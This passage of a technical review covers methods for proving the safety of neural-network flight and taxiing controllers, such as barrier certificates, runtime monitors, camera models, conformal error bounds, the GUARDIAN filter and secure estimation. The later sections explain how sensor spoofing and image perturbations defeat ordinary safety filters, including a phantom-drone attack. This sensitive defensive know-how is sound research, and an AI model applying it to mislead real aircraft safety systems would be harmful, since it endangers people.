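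For the one-axis drone at 2 m, the envelope would require an inward speed of at least 0.2 m/s. At 1.9 m, it would permit any outward speed up to 0.8 m/s. The verifier would check the policy against such limits at every position and for every allowed reading error. It would not need to calculate any flight paths, because the proof about the envelope already covers the motion that follows each command.

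The formulas usually contain products of variables, such as the square of a speed in a braking distance, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate them with linear conditions and use exact reasoning where the approximation is inconclusive. They tested the method on cruise control, steering under uncertainty and vertical collision avoidance. For the collision-avoidance networks, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and listed every counterexample region in others, whereas the 2026 competition checked only ten seconds. The approach requires a good envelope to start with, and finding one for a racing drone near the limits of its motors may be as hard as the original problem.

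### Checking the certificate in flight

When the state space is too large to verify before take-off, the aircraft can check its certificate during flight, only in the region it is about to enter. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly computes a region certain to contain the next stretch of the flight and verifies the barrier conditions inside it. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning and a fallback controller can take over. The monitor does not need access to the policy, as long as its prediction covers everything the policy might do.

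The reduction can be very large, since a region that spans a tenth of the range of each of 12 state variables occupies a trillionth of the state space. But if the monitor observes the aircraft every τ seconds and the fallback needs h seconds to make the aircraft safe, each check must cover the next 2τ + h seconds and finish within τ. For example, a monitor that runs ten times a second with a one-second fallback must verify the next 1.2 seconds of flight within a tenth of a second. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor that meets these conditions warns before the aircraft enters a region where the certificate fails.

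The monitor was demonstrated on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The theorem guarantees a timely warning, so safety still depends on a fallback that works from any state in which the warning may come. The theorem also assumes that the monitor observes the true state. If an attack perturbs the sensor readings by a bounded amount, the monitor would have to start from every state consistent with those readings, which makes the region larger and the check slower. If the attacker controls a sensor that the monitor relies on, the monitor may verify safety from a state the aircraft is not in.

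## Handling cameras and learned perception

The one-axis drone's sensor follows the equation y = x + δ, which gives every possible reading at every position. No such equation exists for a camera, because an image depends on the aircraft's state and also on the light, the weather, tyre marks on the runway and dirt on the lens. A proof requires the set of all images that the camera could deliver at each state. The proof doesn't apply to a flight in which the camera delivers an image outside that set, but including too many images that no camera would take will probably make the proof fail.

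Researchers have four main substitutes for the missing equation. They can start from a known image and let every pixel vary by up to ε. They can train a second neural network to generate the images, or build a three-dimensional model of the scene and calculate what the camera would see. Or they can ignore the images and bound the error in the position that the perception software reports.

### The taxiing problem

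Much of this research uses the taxiing aeroplane that Lin and colleagues also studied. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, simulated it as a Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The state has two parts, the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. Software crops the picture, turns it grey, shrinks it to 8 rows of 16 pixels and shifts the brightness so that the average pixel is 0.5. A network called TaxiNet estimates p and θ from these 128 numbers, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

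φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

The hats mark estimates, p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 m to one side of the centreline and parallel to it steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centreline, and so turns at about 3.7 degrees per second.

The rule also shows how large an estimation error has to be to cause harm. If p̂ is always wrong by 3 m, the aircraft settles 3 m from the centreline. A constant heading error of c degrees moves it 0.44c/0.74 ≈ 0.6c metres to the side. A constant error of 10 m in position or 17 degrees in heading is therefore enough to put the aircraft at the edge of the runway.

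Rober and colleagues let every pixel vary during flight, which works well because the aircraft has an image to start from. Before take-off there is no image, so engineers would first need to know the correct one for every p and θ. Katz and colleagues add that pixel noise does not represent changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator received the aircraft's state and two extra numbers between −1 and 1, which it could use for anything the state does not determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained the GAN on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

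Most verifiers could not handle the structure of the generator that drew good images. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy that generator's output. They also tried training the plain network directly against the discriminator, but the resulting network seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes.

The generator outputs the same 128 pixels that TaxiNet takes as input, so the two can form a single network with four inputs: p, θ and the two extra numbers. The analysis can then work with ranges of these four numbers instead of images. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each one for all allowed values of the extra numbers, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They restricted the extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator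 often drew flawed images near the ends of the range.

One proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position, provided that its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward. Even with perfect estimates and continuous steering, an aircraft that points 10 degrees outward near the edge moves about 0.4 m farther out before it turns back, so it leaves the runway if it starts closer to the edge than that. A second proof covers starts on the runway with heading errors of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the reachable set shrinks to a small invariant set near the centreline, so this result holds indefinitely.

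Both proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. To measure what this leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image in the generator's range. In the worst match, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. The small difference is encouraging, but the proof doesn't account for it, and nobody showed that it changes TaxiNet's estimate only a little. The training images also came from one stretch of one simulated runway. The generator could not learn how a wet runway or a low sun looks, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

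### Proving one part and sampling the other

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the gap between real and generated images in its proof. It assumes that for every state and every visual condition, the generator can produce an image within ε of the real one. The verifier then lets each generated image vary by up to ε, so the proof also covers the real images. Covering an attack that shifts each pixel by up to ε′ would only require increasing this allowance to ε + ε′.

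Verifying every starting state this way would take too much computation, so Ma and colleagues draw N starting states at random. For each one, they try to prove safety over K steps for every image within the allowance. If V of the N proofs succeed, then with confidence 1 − η the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/η) / 2N).

The analysis used 2,000 starting states. At 95 percent confidence, the formula subtracts 0.03, so it can never give more than 97 percent, even if every proof succeeds. This is a weakness of the formula, since the 3/N rule for flawless tests would give 99.85 percent from the same data.

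The probability is only over the aircraft's starting state. The proof assumes the worst case for the images it covers, so an attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by choosing among them. However, an attacker could wait for a flight that starts in a vulnerable state.

Ma and colleagues also train the policy to be easier to verify. They penalise fast growth in the computed limits on the vehicle's sideways position, train more on the starting states that are hardest to verify, and gradually increase K. They tested the method on aircraft taxiing, on lane following in a driving simulator and on a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. In all three settings, it gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier methods, and the policies drove about as well as ones trained by reinforcement learning.

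The weak point is ε, for which Ma and colleagues give no measured value. They say that the assumption requires enough training data and a rich enough generator. For the real car, they adapted the simulator's generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. A sample of that size could not show that a bound holds for every position and lighting condition.

### Larger images

Both projects used images of 128 pixels, while the Delft racing drone's images have 147,456. Two other recent projects have used larger images, but still smaller than the drone's.

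In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) verified policies that use 96-by-96-pixel grey images. Unlike a GAN, their camera model has no extra inputs, so it produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that a GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, which forces the verifier to allow for a wide and arbitrary range of images at every step. On four simulated tasks lasting 20 steps, their model narrowed the computed range of the safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69. It also matched the simulator's images more closely than a GAN did.

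Some of that precision comes from using only one image per state, which ignores changes in lighting. In a car-braking task, runs with the model differed from runs with the simulator's images by an average of 4.45 percent of the state range, and the proof does not account for this difference. Geng and colleagues also train the model so that the policy responds to the model's images as it does to real ones. This improves accuracy, but they found that weighting this goal too heavily fits the model to the policy instead of the camera.

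In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the extra inputs but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as lighting, so that a range for that input is a range of real conditions. They tested their verification method on a car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

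| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images from a GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images from a GAN, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images from the new camera model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backward from collisions settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells in the second row. In the last row, all but three of the undecided cells had yet to be analyzed.

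The colour result depends on a simplified perception network. Its average error in estimating distance is 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the benchmark's original network, which has 1.73 million parameters. In a separate test limited to about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with the simplified network and only 10 with the original. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

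Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera. On the taxiing images, their best model has a typical error of 0.032 per pixel. Rober and colleagues steered an unprotected aircraft off the runway with changes of the same order, 0.021 per pixel. Modelling errors do less harm than errors of the same size chosen by an attacker, but a close visual match is not enough to transfer a proof to a real aircraft.

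### Calculating the image from geometry

A geometric model of the scene can replace the learned generator, with images computed using optics. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. It calculates limits on every pixel's value that hold across a whole range of camera positions and angles. It can handle 750,000 blobs and runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method of this kind, which used scenes built from flat surfaces.

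The limits are rigorous for the model, but they are guaranteed for the real scene only if the blobs match it. A model of a dry runway at noon does not include rain or a line that someone painted the night before a flight. Engineers can include some changes in the calculation, such as an object moving by a limited amount, but only if they anticipate them.

### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

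A perception contract specifies, for each state, a set of estimates that the perception software may report. Engineers then prove that the aircraft is safe for every estimate in that set. Because the proof doesn't involve images, the camera can have any resolution and the network can be any size. The error bounds that Lin and colleagues measured for the taxiing aeroplane are a simple contract, with the same limits at every state.

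*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to automatic landing by camera. It also describes an approach that works in the opposite order, first calculating how much perception error the landing can tolerate and then looking for states where the software exceeds that limit.

An inverse perception contract maps a state estimate to a set of states that should contain the true one, which is what a controller needs in flight. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) tested this on a real quadcopter that used a printed marker to find its landing pad. The main source of error was that the camera and the motion-tracking system were not synchronised. A contract learned from such data covers the faults that occurred during measurement, but not a forged marker.

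### Error bounds from calibration data

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a bound with a known probability. Engineers collect n images for which they know the true position and record the estimator's errors s₁, …, sₙ. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest error. Then the error on the next image satisfies

P(sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the n + 1 errors are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1). This argument works for any network. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.01, k is 99, so q is the largest calibration error.

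This guarantee covers one image. If the aircraft updates its steering once a second for 16 seconds, the probability that at least one error exceeds q could be as high as 16 percent. Engineers can limit that probability to at most 1 percent by setting α = 0.01/16 for each image, which requires at least 1,599 calibration images. Alternatively, they can record the largest error in each of 99 complete runs and treat each run as a single data point.

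Conditions also change over time, which breaks exchangeability. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving older data less weight. The paper uses this method to bound errors in a drone's motion model, for example in wind, but the same formula would apply to a camera. The latest error has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, where ρ is slightly below 1. The unknown next error has weight 1, and the formula treats it as infinite. Its share of the total weight is always more than 1 − ρ, so a 99 percent bound is finite only if ρ is above 0.99, which limits how quickly the system can discount old data.

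### What an attacker does to the bound

An attack breaks exchangeability, and invalidates random test flights, because the attacker chooses the next image. If the attacker can push every error above q, the true coverage is zero, even though the formula still gives 99 percent. Collecting more unaltered images doesn't fix this. Calibrating on attacked images protects only against attacks like those in the calibration set.

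If the attacker can shift each pixel by at most ε, a verifier can correct the bound. The true image must lie within ε of the one the aircraft received, and a method such as CROWN can calculate a limit, Δ, on how far the estimate could differ between the two images. The error on the true image is at most q with probability 1 − α, so the error on the altered image is at most q + Δ with the same probability. Rober and colleagues also add the two parts, but they use an assumed limit on the estimator's error instead of q. Linus Jeary and colleagues combined conformal prediction with network verifiers in 2024.

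The drawback is a wider bound. Suppose the position estimate is a weighted sum of pixel values, and changing any one pixel from black to white moves the estimate by 1 m. With ε = 0.021 and 128 pixels, Δ is 0.021 × 128, or about 2.7 m, which is more than a quarter of the distance to the runway's edge.

For networks too large to verify, Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed a different repair in 2022. They average the error score over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how much a small change to the image can affect the score. This means running the network many times for each image, and it widens the bound. Ge Yan and colleagues later pointed out that the original guarantee ignored the error from averaging over a finite number of copies.

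Neither repair fully covers a closed loop. An attack moves the aircraft to places it would not normally go, where the estimator may be less accurate. After the first few false images, even the unaltered camera view no longer resembles the calibration data. Engineers would need a value of q that holds at every state the attacker could force the aircraft into.

### Paint, glare and projected light

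A pixel bound doesn't suit attacks on the scene itself. In the weighted sum above, a painted stripe that turns three pixels from black to white moves the estimate by 3 m, more than changing all 128 pixels by 0.021 does. A bound that allowed for this stripe would need ε = 1, which permits every possible image, so no policy could be proved safe under it.

Glare can change pixels it doesn't reach, because the software adjusts the whole image to keep its average brightness at 0.5. If glare brightens 16 of TaxiNet's 128 pixels by 0.5, the average rises by 0.0625, and the software darkens every pixel by that amount. The pixels outside the glare therefore change by about three times the 0.021 change in the attack on the taxiing aircraft.

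Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab used three small stickers on the road to make a Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, a group at Ben-Gurion University made driver-assistance systems react to projected images of people and road markings.

An attacker who uses paint is weaker in one respect than one who can alter pixels. Paint stays in place, so its position in successive images follows from the aircraft's motion, whereas a pixel attacker can make unrelated changes at every step. A proof could describe a painted stripe by its position, width and brightness, which adds three inputs to the camera model instead of 128. Refaeli and colleagues simplified their wildfire checks in the same way by representing a brighter fire with one number.

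Such a proof could also show that some highly visible attacks are harmless. Suppose someone paints a false centreline 4 m from the real one, and TaxiNet follows it. Many pixels change completely, but the position estimate is off by a constant 4 m, so the aircraft settles 6 m from the runway's edge.

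## Correcting unsafe commands during flight

The proofs for taxiing aircraft needed a small network, a model of the camera, or both. Another approach checks each of the policy's commands just before the actuators carry it out, instead of proving the policy safe. The policy can then be any size, because the guarantee depends only on the checker. But the checker needs the aircraft's state, which it usually gets from the same sensors that the attacker can falsify.

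### Switching to a backup controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, an early version of what aviation engineers call run-time assurance. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers can prove safe, and a switch between them. The switch allows the complex controller's command if the backup could still keep the aircraft safe one step later, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, it uses the backup's command. So if the backup can keep the aircraft safe at the start, it can still do so after every step, whatever the complex controller commands.

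The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, works similarly, with a human pilot as the unproved controller. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery, rolling upright and pulling up, and takes over when that path would come too close to the ground.

Switching between the policy and the backup can make the flight jerky. Suppose the one-axis drone's policy commands 3 m/s outward, the backup flies inward at 1 m/s, the air is calm and the readings are accurate. At 1.6 m, the policy's command is acceptable because even a tailwind would take the drone only to 1.92 m, within the 2 m limit. The drone moves to 1.9 m, where the same command would take it past the limit. The backup flies it back to 1.6 m over three steps, and the cycle repeats.

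### Making the smallest safe change

A safety filter changes the command only as much as it has to. Most filters use a barrier function B, which is non-negative only inside an invariant set, and limit how fast B may fall. For the one-axis drone's upper limit, let B(x) = 2 − x and require B(x⁺) ≥ 0.5B(x), so that each step uses up at most half of the remaining distance. With the worst wind, this means

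u ≤ 5(2 − x) − 0.2.

At 1.6 m, the drone may fly outward at up to 1.8 m/s. The permitted speed falls as the drone approaches the limit, and in calm air the drone settles at 1.96 m.

For a real aircraft, engineers usually write the motion as a part that doesn't depend on the command plus a part proportional to it. B then changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)·u, where a is the rate without any command and b describes how each part of the command affects it. If the policy commands u_π, the filter solves this problem at every step:

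minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to a(x) + b(x)·u + γB(x) ≥ 0.

The constant γ sets how fast B may fall. If u_π meets the condition, the filter does not change it. If u_π falls short by s, the smallest correction is s·b/‖b‖², which moves the command in the direction that raises B fastest. Each additional obstacle adds a condition, but a computer can still find the smallest correction quickly.

Position limits need an extra step because a quadrotor controls its acceleration, which doesn't change its distance from an obstacle immediately. So the filter also limits the speed of approach. For example, it might allow 2 m/s when the obstacle is 1 m away and 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away.

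Rahmadiansah (2026) simulated such a filter in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*. The filter kept the quadrotor at the required distance from obstacles, but with no more than a millimetre to spare, whereas without the filter it came up to 1.594 m too close. Making the smallest possible change to a command often means flying at the edge of the permitted region, where any error in the position matters. Rahmadiansah assumes that the filter receives the true position and velocity, and that the optimisation problem always has a solution, although tight acceleration limits can leave it without one.

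Filters also work on real drones. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) flew a 38-gram quadrotor past an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind, using a filter that ran 100 times a second. During the flight, a network learned how the real motion differed from the filter's model, and the quadrotor kept farther from the obstacle after its first encounter with the wind. The network corrects errors in the aircraft model, not in the sensors. It learns from measured states, so false readings would also corrupt its training data.

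### Why an ordinary filter fails under attack

Suppose the one-axis drone is at 1.9 m, the attacker subtracts 0.3 m from the reading, and the policy commands a high outward speed. The filter receives 1.6 m and allows 1.8 m/s. With the wind behind it, the drone reaches 2.10 m in one step. If the attacker keeps subtracting 0.3 m, the drone drifts out towards 2.3 m while its reading never exceeds 2 m.

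The filter solved its optimisation problem correctly at every step, but for the wrong position. In 2024, Daniel Arnström and André Teixeira showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing the aircraft model or the safe set. By observing the state estimator's inputs and outputs, the attacker can learn enough to make the estimate look safer than the true state. In their simulation, a pendulum left its safe set despite the filter.

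To fix this, the filter must choose a single command that satisfies the condition at every state consistent with the reading. Agrawal and Panagou prove that this keeps the system safe whenever the estimator supplies a set guaranteed to contain the true state. For a reading of 1.6 m, the worst possible position is 1.9 m, so the filter allows only 5(2 − 1.9) − 0.2 = 0.3 m/s. The drone then gets no farther than 1.95 m. The drone also stops earlier when nobody attacks, at 1.66 m instead of 1.96 m in calm air with accurate readings.

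### Three ways to add a margin

Checking every possible state is easy on one axis but hard for a drone with many state variables. Several filters therefore check the condition only at the estimate x̂ and require some margin:

a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + γB(x̂) ≥ margin.

| Type of barrier function | Margin | If the estimate's error is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust | M(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) | there may be no acceptable command |
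| Robust | k₁‖b‖ + k₂‖b‖² | the filter protects only an enlarged set |
| Adaptive robust | the same form, with k₁ and k₂ retuned at every step | the filter protects only an enlarged set |

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first type. M is a limit on the estimate's error, and L₁ and L₂ are limits on how much a + γB and b can change per unit of change in the state. The margin therefore covers the most the condition's value could drop between the estimated state and the true state. It grows with the size of the command because the command's effect is also uncertain.

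That dependence can make the problem impossible to solve. Increasing the size of the command by one unit raises the left side by at most ‖b‖ and the margin by ML₂. If ML₂ is at least as large as ‖b‖, a larger command cannot help, and the aircraft has to be safe enough without any command. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the filter violate the condition slightly, at a penalty, so that the problem always has a solution. The resulting command may be unsafe.

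The tests used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its balance. When its lean angle was misreported by a constant 0.2, the ordinary filter let it leave the safe set, but the measurement-robust filter did not. The second test estimated the position and lean angle from camera images, using a model trained on 800 of them, and gave the same result. The successful run is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, and the values of L₁ and L₂ came from sampling a grid, which can miss the steepest changes.

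The second type doesn't need M to calculate a command. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat a wrong estimate as a wrong command. If the filter's command at the estimate differs by at most d from its command at the true state, the difference lowers the rate of change of B by at most d‖b‖. The first part of the margin, k₁‖b‖, covers this completely when d is at most k₁. For a larger d, the second part limits the damage, and B can fall no lower than

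−(d − k₁)² / (4γk₂).

On the one-axis drone, the filter changes its command by 5 m/s for every metre the measured position changes, so a 0.3 m position error puts the command off by 1.5 m/s. With k₁ = 1.5, the drone stays within the 2 m limit. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.25, the formula gives −0.05, and the drone can indeed reach 2.05 m. This enlarged set is acceptable if engineers left room for it, but not if there is a wall at 2 m.

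Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that their filter always has a solution where an ordinary one does, provided that the commands have no limits, but real motors do limit them. High gains can also make a filter too cautious. In one simulation with k₁ = k₂ = 2 and an error of only 0.1, a vehicle stayed near the middle of its corridor instead of following its planned path. Very high gains can reduce the protection, because they make the command change more sharply with the estimate, which increases d.

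In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) choose new gains at every step, keeping them low except where the robot needs the margin. They tested this on a tracked robot that had to avoid obstacles on a raised platform. With no margin, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With fixed gains, it stayed safe but deviated from its planned path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds with adaptive gains.

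The adaptive version has two weaknesses against an attacker. First, its gains depend on d, the largest change in the command that the estimation error could cause. The software approximates d by trying a sample of possible states, 100 in the simulations, and an attacker can choose a state that the sample missed. Second, the error limit came from the estimator's 95 percent confidence interval, which describes ordinary noise. A carefully altered image could increase the error without widening the interval.

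### How GUARDIAN works

None of these three methods explains how to find the error limit when an attacker has altered a camera image. GUARDIAN, the filter of Rober and colleagues, calculates the possible states from the image itself. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the image received and allows every pixel to differ from the true one by up to ε.
2. It uses CROWN to bound the estimator network's output for all those images, then widens the bounds by a limit on the estimator's own error. The result is a box of states that contains the true one.
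3. It calculates the worst safety value that the policy's command could lead to from any state in the box, under any disturbance. If this is not negative, the command stands.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the one that makes this worst value as high as possible.

Rober and colleagues calculate the safety value, which is the Hamilton–Jacobi value V, before the flight. They use its traditional form, which assumes that the best command for the true state is always available. V(x) ≥ 0 therefore means that some sequence of commands can still keep an aircraft in state x safe.

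The true state could be anywhere in the box, and in step 4 even the best command may give a negative value for some states there. The proof still works if one steering direction improves the value for every state near the edge of the set that V marks as safe. Suppose that direction is to the right. The true state is safe, so some steering angle would keep it safe. Turning fully right is at least as good as that angle, so the filter can command a full right turn without identifying the true state.

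In the taxiing test, the aeroplane could steer by up to 12 degrees. An attacker with a copy of the estimator network changed each pixel by up to 0.021, or about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white. This steered an unprotected aeroplane off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aeroplane stayed on the runway. Between 233 and 236 m along it, some of the states in the box were outside the safe set, and the filter commanded a full right turn. Each step took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, about a third of the 0.1 seconds available.

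Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories with different starting states and disturbances, and all of them stayed on the runway. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the trajectories all started from possible states in a single attacked run. At every step, the software also moved any state that had left the computed box back into it, so the test couldn't have revealed whether the box failed to contain the true state.

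A second test shows the benefit of recalculating the box at every step. A simulated vehicle measured its distance from four landmarks, and the attacker could alter each measurement by up to 0.05. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the measurements gave little information in the perpendicular direction, and the attack caused larger errors. GUARDIAN's boxes grew where this happened, so the filter kept the vehicle farther from the boundary. With GUARDIAN, all 20 sample trajectories for each arrangement of landmarks stayed safe, while an ordinary Hamilton–Jacobi filter let some trajectories leave the safe region.

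Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with the three barrier methods on a system with one state variable and a sensor that was much easier to attack near the lower limit. With reading errors of 0.1, the measurement-robust and robust filters were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the adaptive filter let the system cross the lower limit. With errors of 0.2, the measurement-robust filter's optimization problem sometimes had no solution, and the robust and adaptive filters no longer guaranteed the original limits. GUARDIAN kept the system safe in both cases. However, Rober and colleagues designed GUARDIAN and chose this example themselves, and the other three filters were not designed for deliberate attacks.

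### What GUARDIAN's guarantee assumes

The method needs a single safe steering direction. This works well at the edges of a runway, where every position near the left edge calls for a right turn, but much less well for an obstacle in the middle. If the aeroplane might be slightly to either side of the obstacle, some possible states call for a left turn and others for a right turn. A strong attack makes the box larger and this conflict more likely. If the check during flight finds such a conflict, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method has no other fallback.

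The proof also covers only one control input, such as a steering angle. With one input, the strongest command in the safe direction is at least as good as any other. With several inputs there may be no such command, because the best combination can differ from one possible state to another. The landmark vehicle had two inputs, but its motion splits into two independent one-input problems. The Delft racing drone's motion doesn't split this way, because each of its four motors affects both height and tilt. Rober and colleagues say the method may still work with several inputs, but they have not proved it.

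V cannot be calculated on a grid for a quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, so Rober and colleagues suggest approximating it with a neural network. The guarantee would then also need a proof that the approximation never marks an unsafe state as safe. The network bounds are a problem for fast aircraft too. The Delft drone issues 16 commands in the 0.032 seconds that GUARDIAN needs for one step, and its images have over a thousand times as many pixels as GUARDIAN's.

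Two of the assumptions concern numbers that engineers must supply. The first is the limit on the estimator's error for unaltered images, which Rober and colleagues propose to find by calibration after training. If a wet runway raises the error above this limit, the box may not contain the true state, even without an attack.

The second number is the attack size ε. GUARDIAN cannot measure the attack, so if the attacker changes pixels by 0.03 and the filter allows for only 0.021, the aeroplane may leave the runway without warning. A much larger ε covers stronger attacks but can make the aeroplane's position too uncertain to steer safely. In the earlier example of a position estimate from 128 pixels, raising ε from 0.021 to 0.08 increases the uncertainty from 2.7 m to more than 10 m in each direction. An aeroplane that appears to be on the centreline could then be at either edge of the runway,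 and no steering direction is safe for both.

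## Keeping a drone safe when a sensor is fully spoofed

GUARDIAN and the barrier filters all need a limit, ε, on how far a reading or an estimate can be from the truth. For a fully spoofed sensor, ε would have to span the sensor's whole range, so a filter using it would have to treat almost every state as possible.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, limit the number of attacked sensors instead. The attacker can pick any s of the aircraft's p sensors and make them report anything at any time. The defender knows s but not which sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker keeps to the same sensors throughout. They argue that hijacking a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state, and that an attacker would be unlikely to give up a sensor once hijacked.

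### How many sensors are enough

Suppose several sensors measure the same position, and an attacker controls the reading of one while the others have no error. If there are two sensors and they read 1 m and −1 m, the defender knows there is an attack but not which reading is right. With three sensors, the two correct readings always agree, so the value that at least two sensors report is the true one. If the attacker makes the false sensor match the others, it does no harm because its reading is then correct.

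If an attacker can spoof up to s sensors, 2s + 1 identical sensors are enough to find the true value, because at least s + 1 readings are correct and at most s can agree on a wrong value. With only 2s sensors, half could report one value and half another, leaving no way to tell which is true. Detecting an attack takes only s + 1 sensors, since at least one is correct and any false value will differ from it.

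Aircraft sensors measure different things, so what each group of sensors reveals also matters. A system is observable if its readings over several steps, together with the known commands, determine its state. A position sensor alone can make a drone observable, because successive positions also reveal its velocity. Two drones a metre apart with the same velocity produce the same velocity readings, so a velocity sensor alone is not enough.

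A system is r-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any r sensors. For linear systems with exact readings, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, distinguish three cases:

| The system stays observable after losing | States that fit the readings |
|---|---|
| any 2s sensors | only the true state |
| any s sensors, but not any 2s | a finite number, including the true state |
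| fewer than s sensors | possibly infinitely many, and some attacks are undetectable |

The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Suppose two different states, a and b, each fit the readings with at most s sensors false. Removing every sensor that is false under either explanation removes at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors are correct under both explanations, so they would give the same readings in both states. This is impossible if the remaining sensors determine the state.

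If states a and b can't be told apart without some set of 2s sensors, the attacker can split those sensors into two groups of s. In state a, the attacker makes the first group report what it would in state b, and in state b, the attacker makes the second group report what it would in state a. The readings are then identical in both states. Fawzi and colleagues compare this to an error-correcting code, which can correct s errors only if any two encoded messages differ in more than 2s symbols.

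They also prove that almost every linear system can correct false readings from just under half of its sensors, the most that any system could. A drone can be an exception, because "almost every" refers to systems with arbitrary coefficients, in which each reading normally depends on every part of the state. A drone with two sensors each for x-position, y-position, x-velocity and y-velocity has eight in total, and the theorem's typical system could correct three false ones out of eight. But only two of the drone's sensors depend on its x-position, and if they disagree, the other six cannot show which is right.

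### From readings to a safe command

Secure state reconstruction finds every state that could explain the readings, and a safety filter then has to choose a command that is acceptable for all of them. At each step the software does the following:

1. It takes the most recent readings and commands.
2. For each possible group of p − s sensors, it assumes that the whole group is correct and looks for a past state that explains the group's readings.
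3. If no state fits, at least one sensor in the group must be false, so it discards the group.
4. It uses the aircraft model and the recorded commands to carry each remaining state forward to the present.
5. It makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies the barrier condition for every remaining state.

At least one group contains only correct sensors, so the true state is always among the candidates.

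For example, suppose the one-axis drone has two position sensors, one exact and one spoofed. One reads 1.9 m and the other reads −1.9 m. Under the earlier filter condition, each step may use up at most half of the remaining distance to a limit. A drone at 1.9 m may therefore fly at no more than 0.3 m/s in the positive direction, and a drone at −1.9 m may fly no faster than that in the negative direction. The filter enforces both speed limits, so it allows any command between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s.

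When the candidate positions are ±1.97 m, the same condition requires u ≤ −0.05 and u ≥ 0.05, so the filter has no solution. Yet u = 0 is still safe, because the wind can then carry the drone no farther than 1.99 m. At ±1.99 m, no command is safe for both candidates, because a drone at 1.99 m needs an inward command of at least 0.1 m/s to withstand the worst wind, and a drone at −1.99 m needs the same in the opposite direction.

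An attacker can lead the filter into this trap by simulating a phantom drone that receives the same commands as the real one, and making the false sensor report the phantom's position. Each command moves both drones equally, so the filter cannot bring them closer together. If the real wind and the phantom's simulated wind blow in opposite directions, the gap grows by 0.04 m per step. If the drones start at ±1.9 m, the filter has no solution after four steps, and no safe command exists after five.

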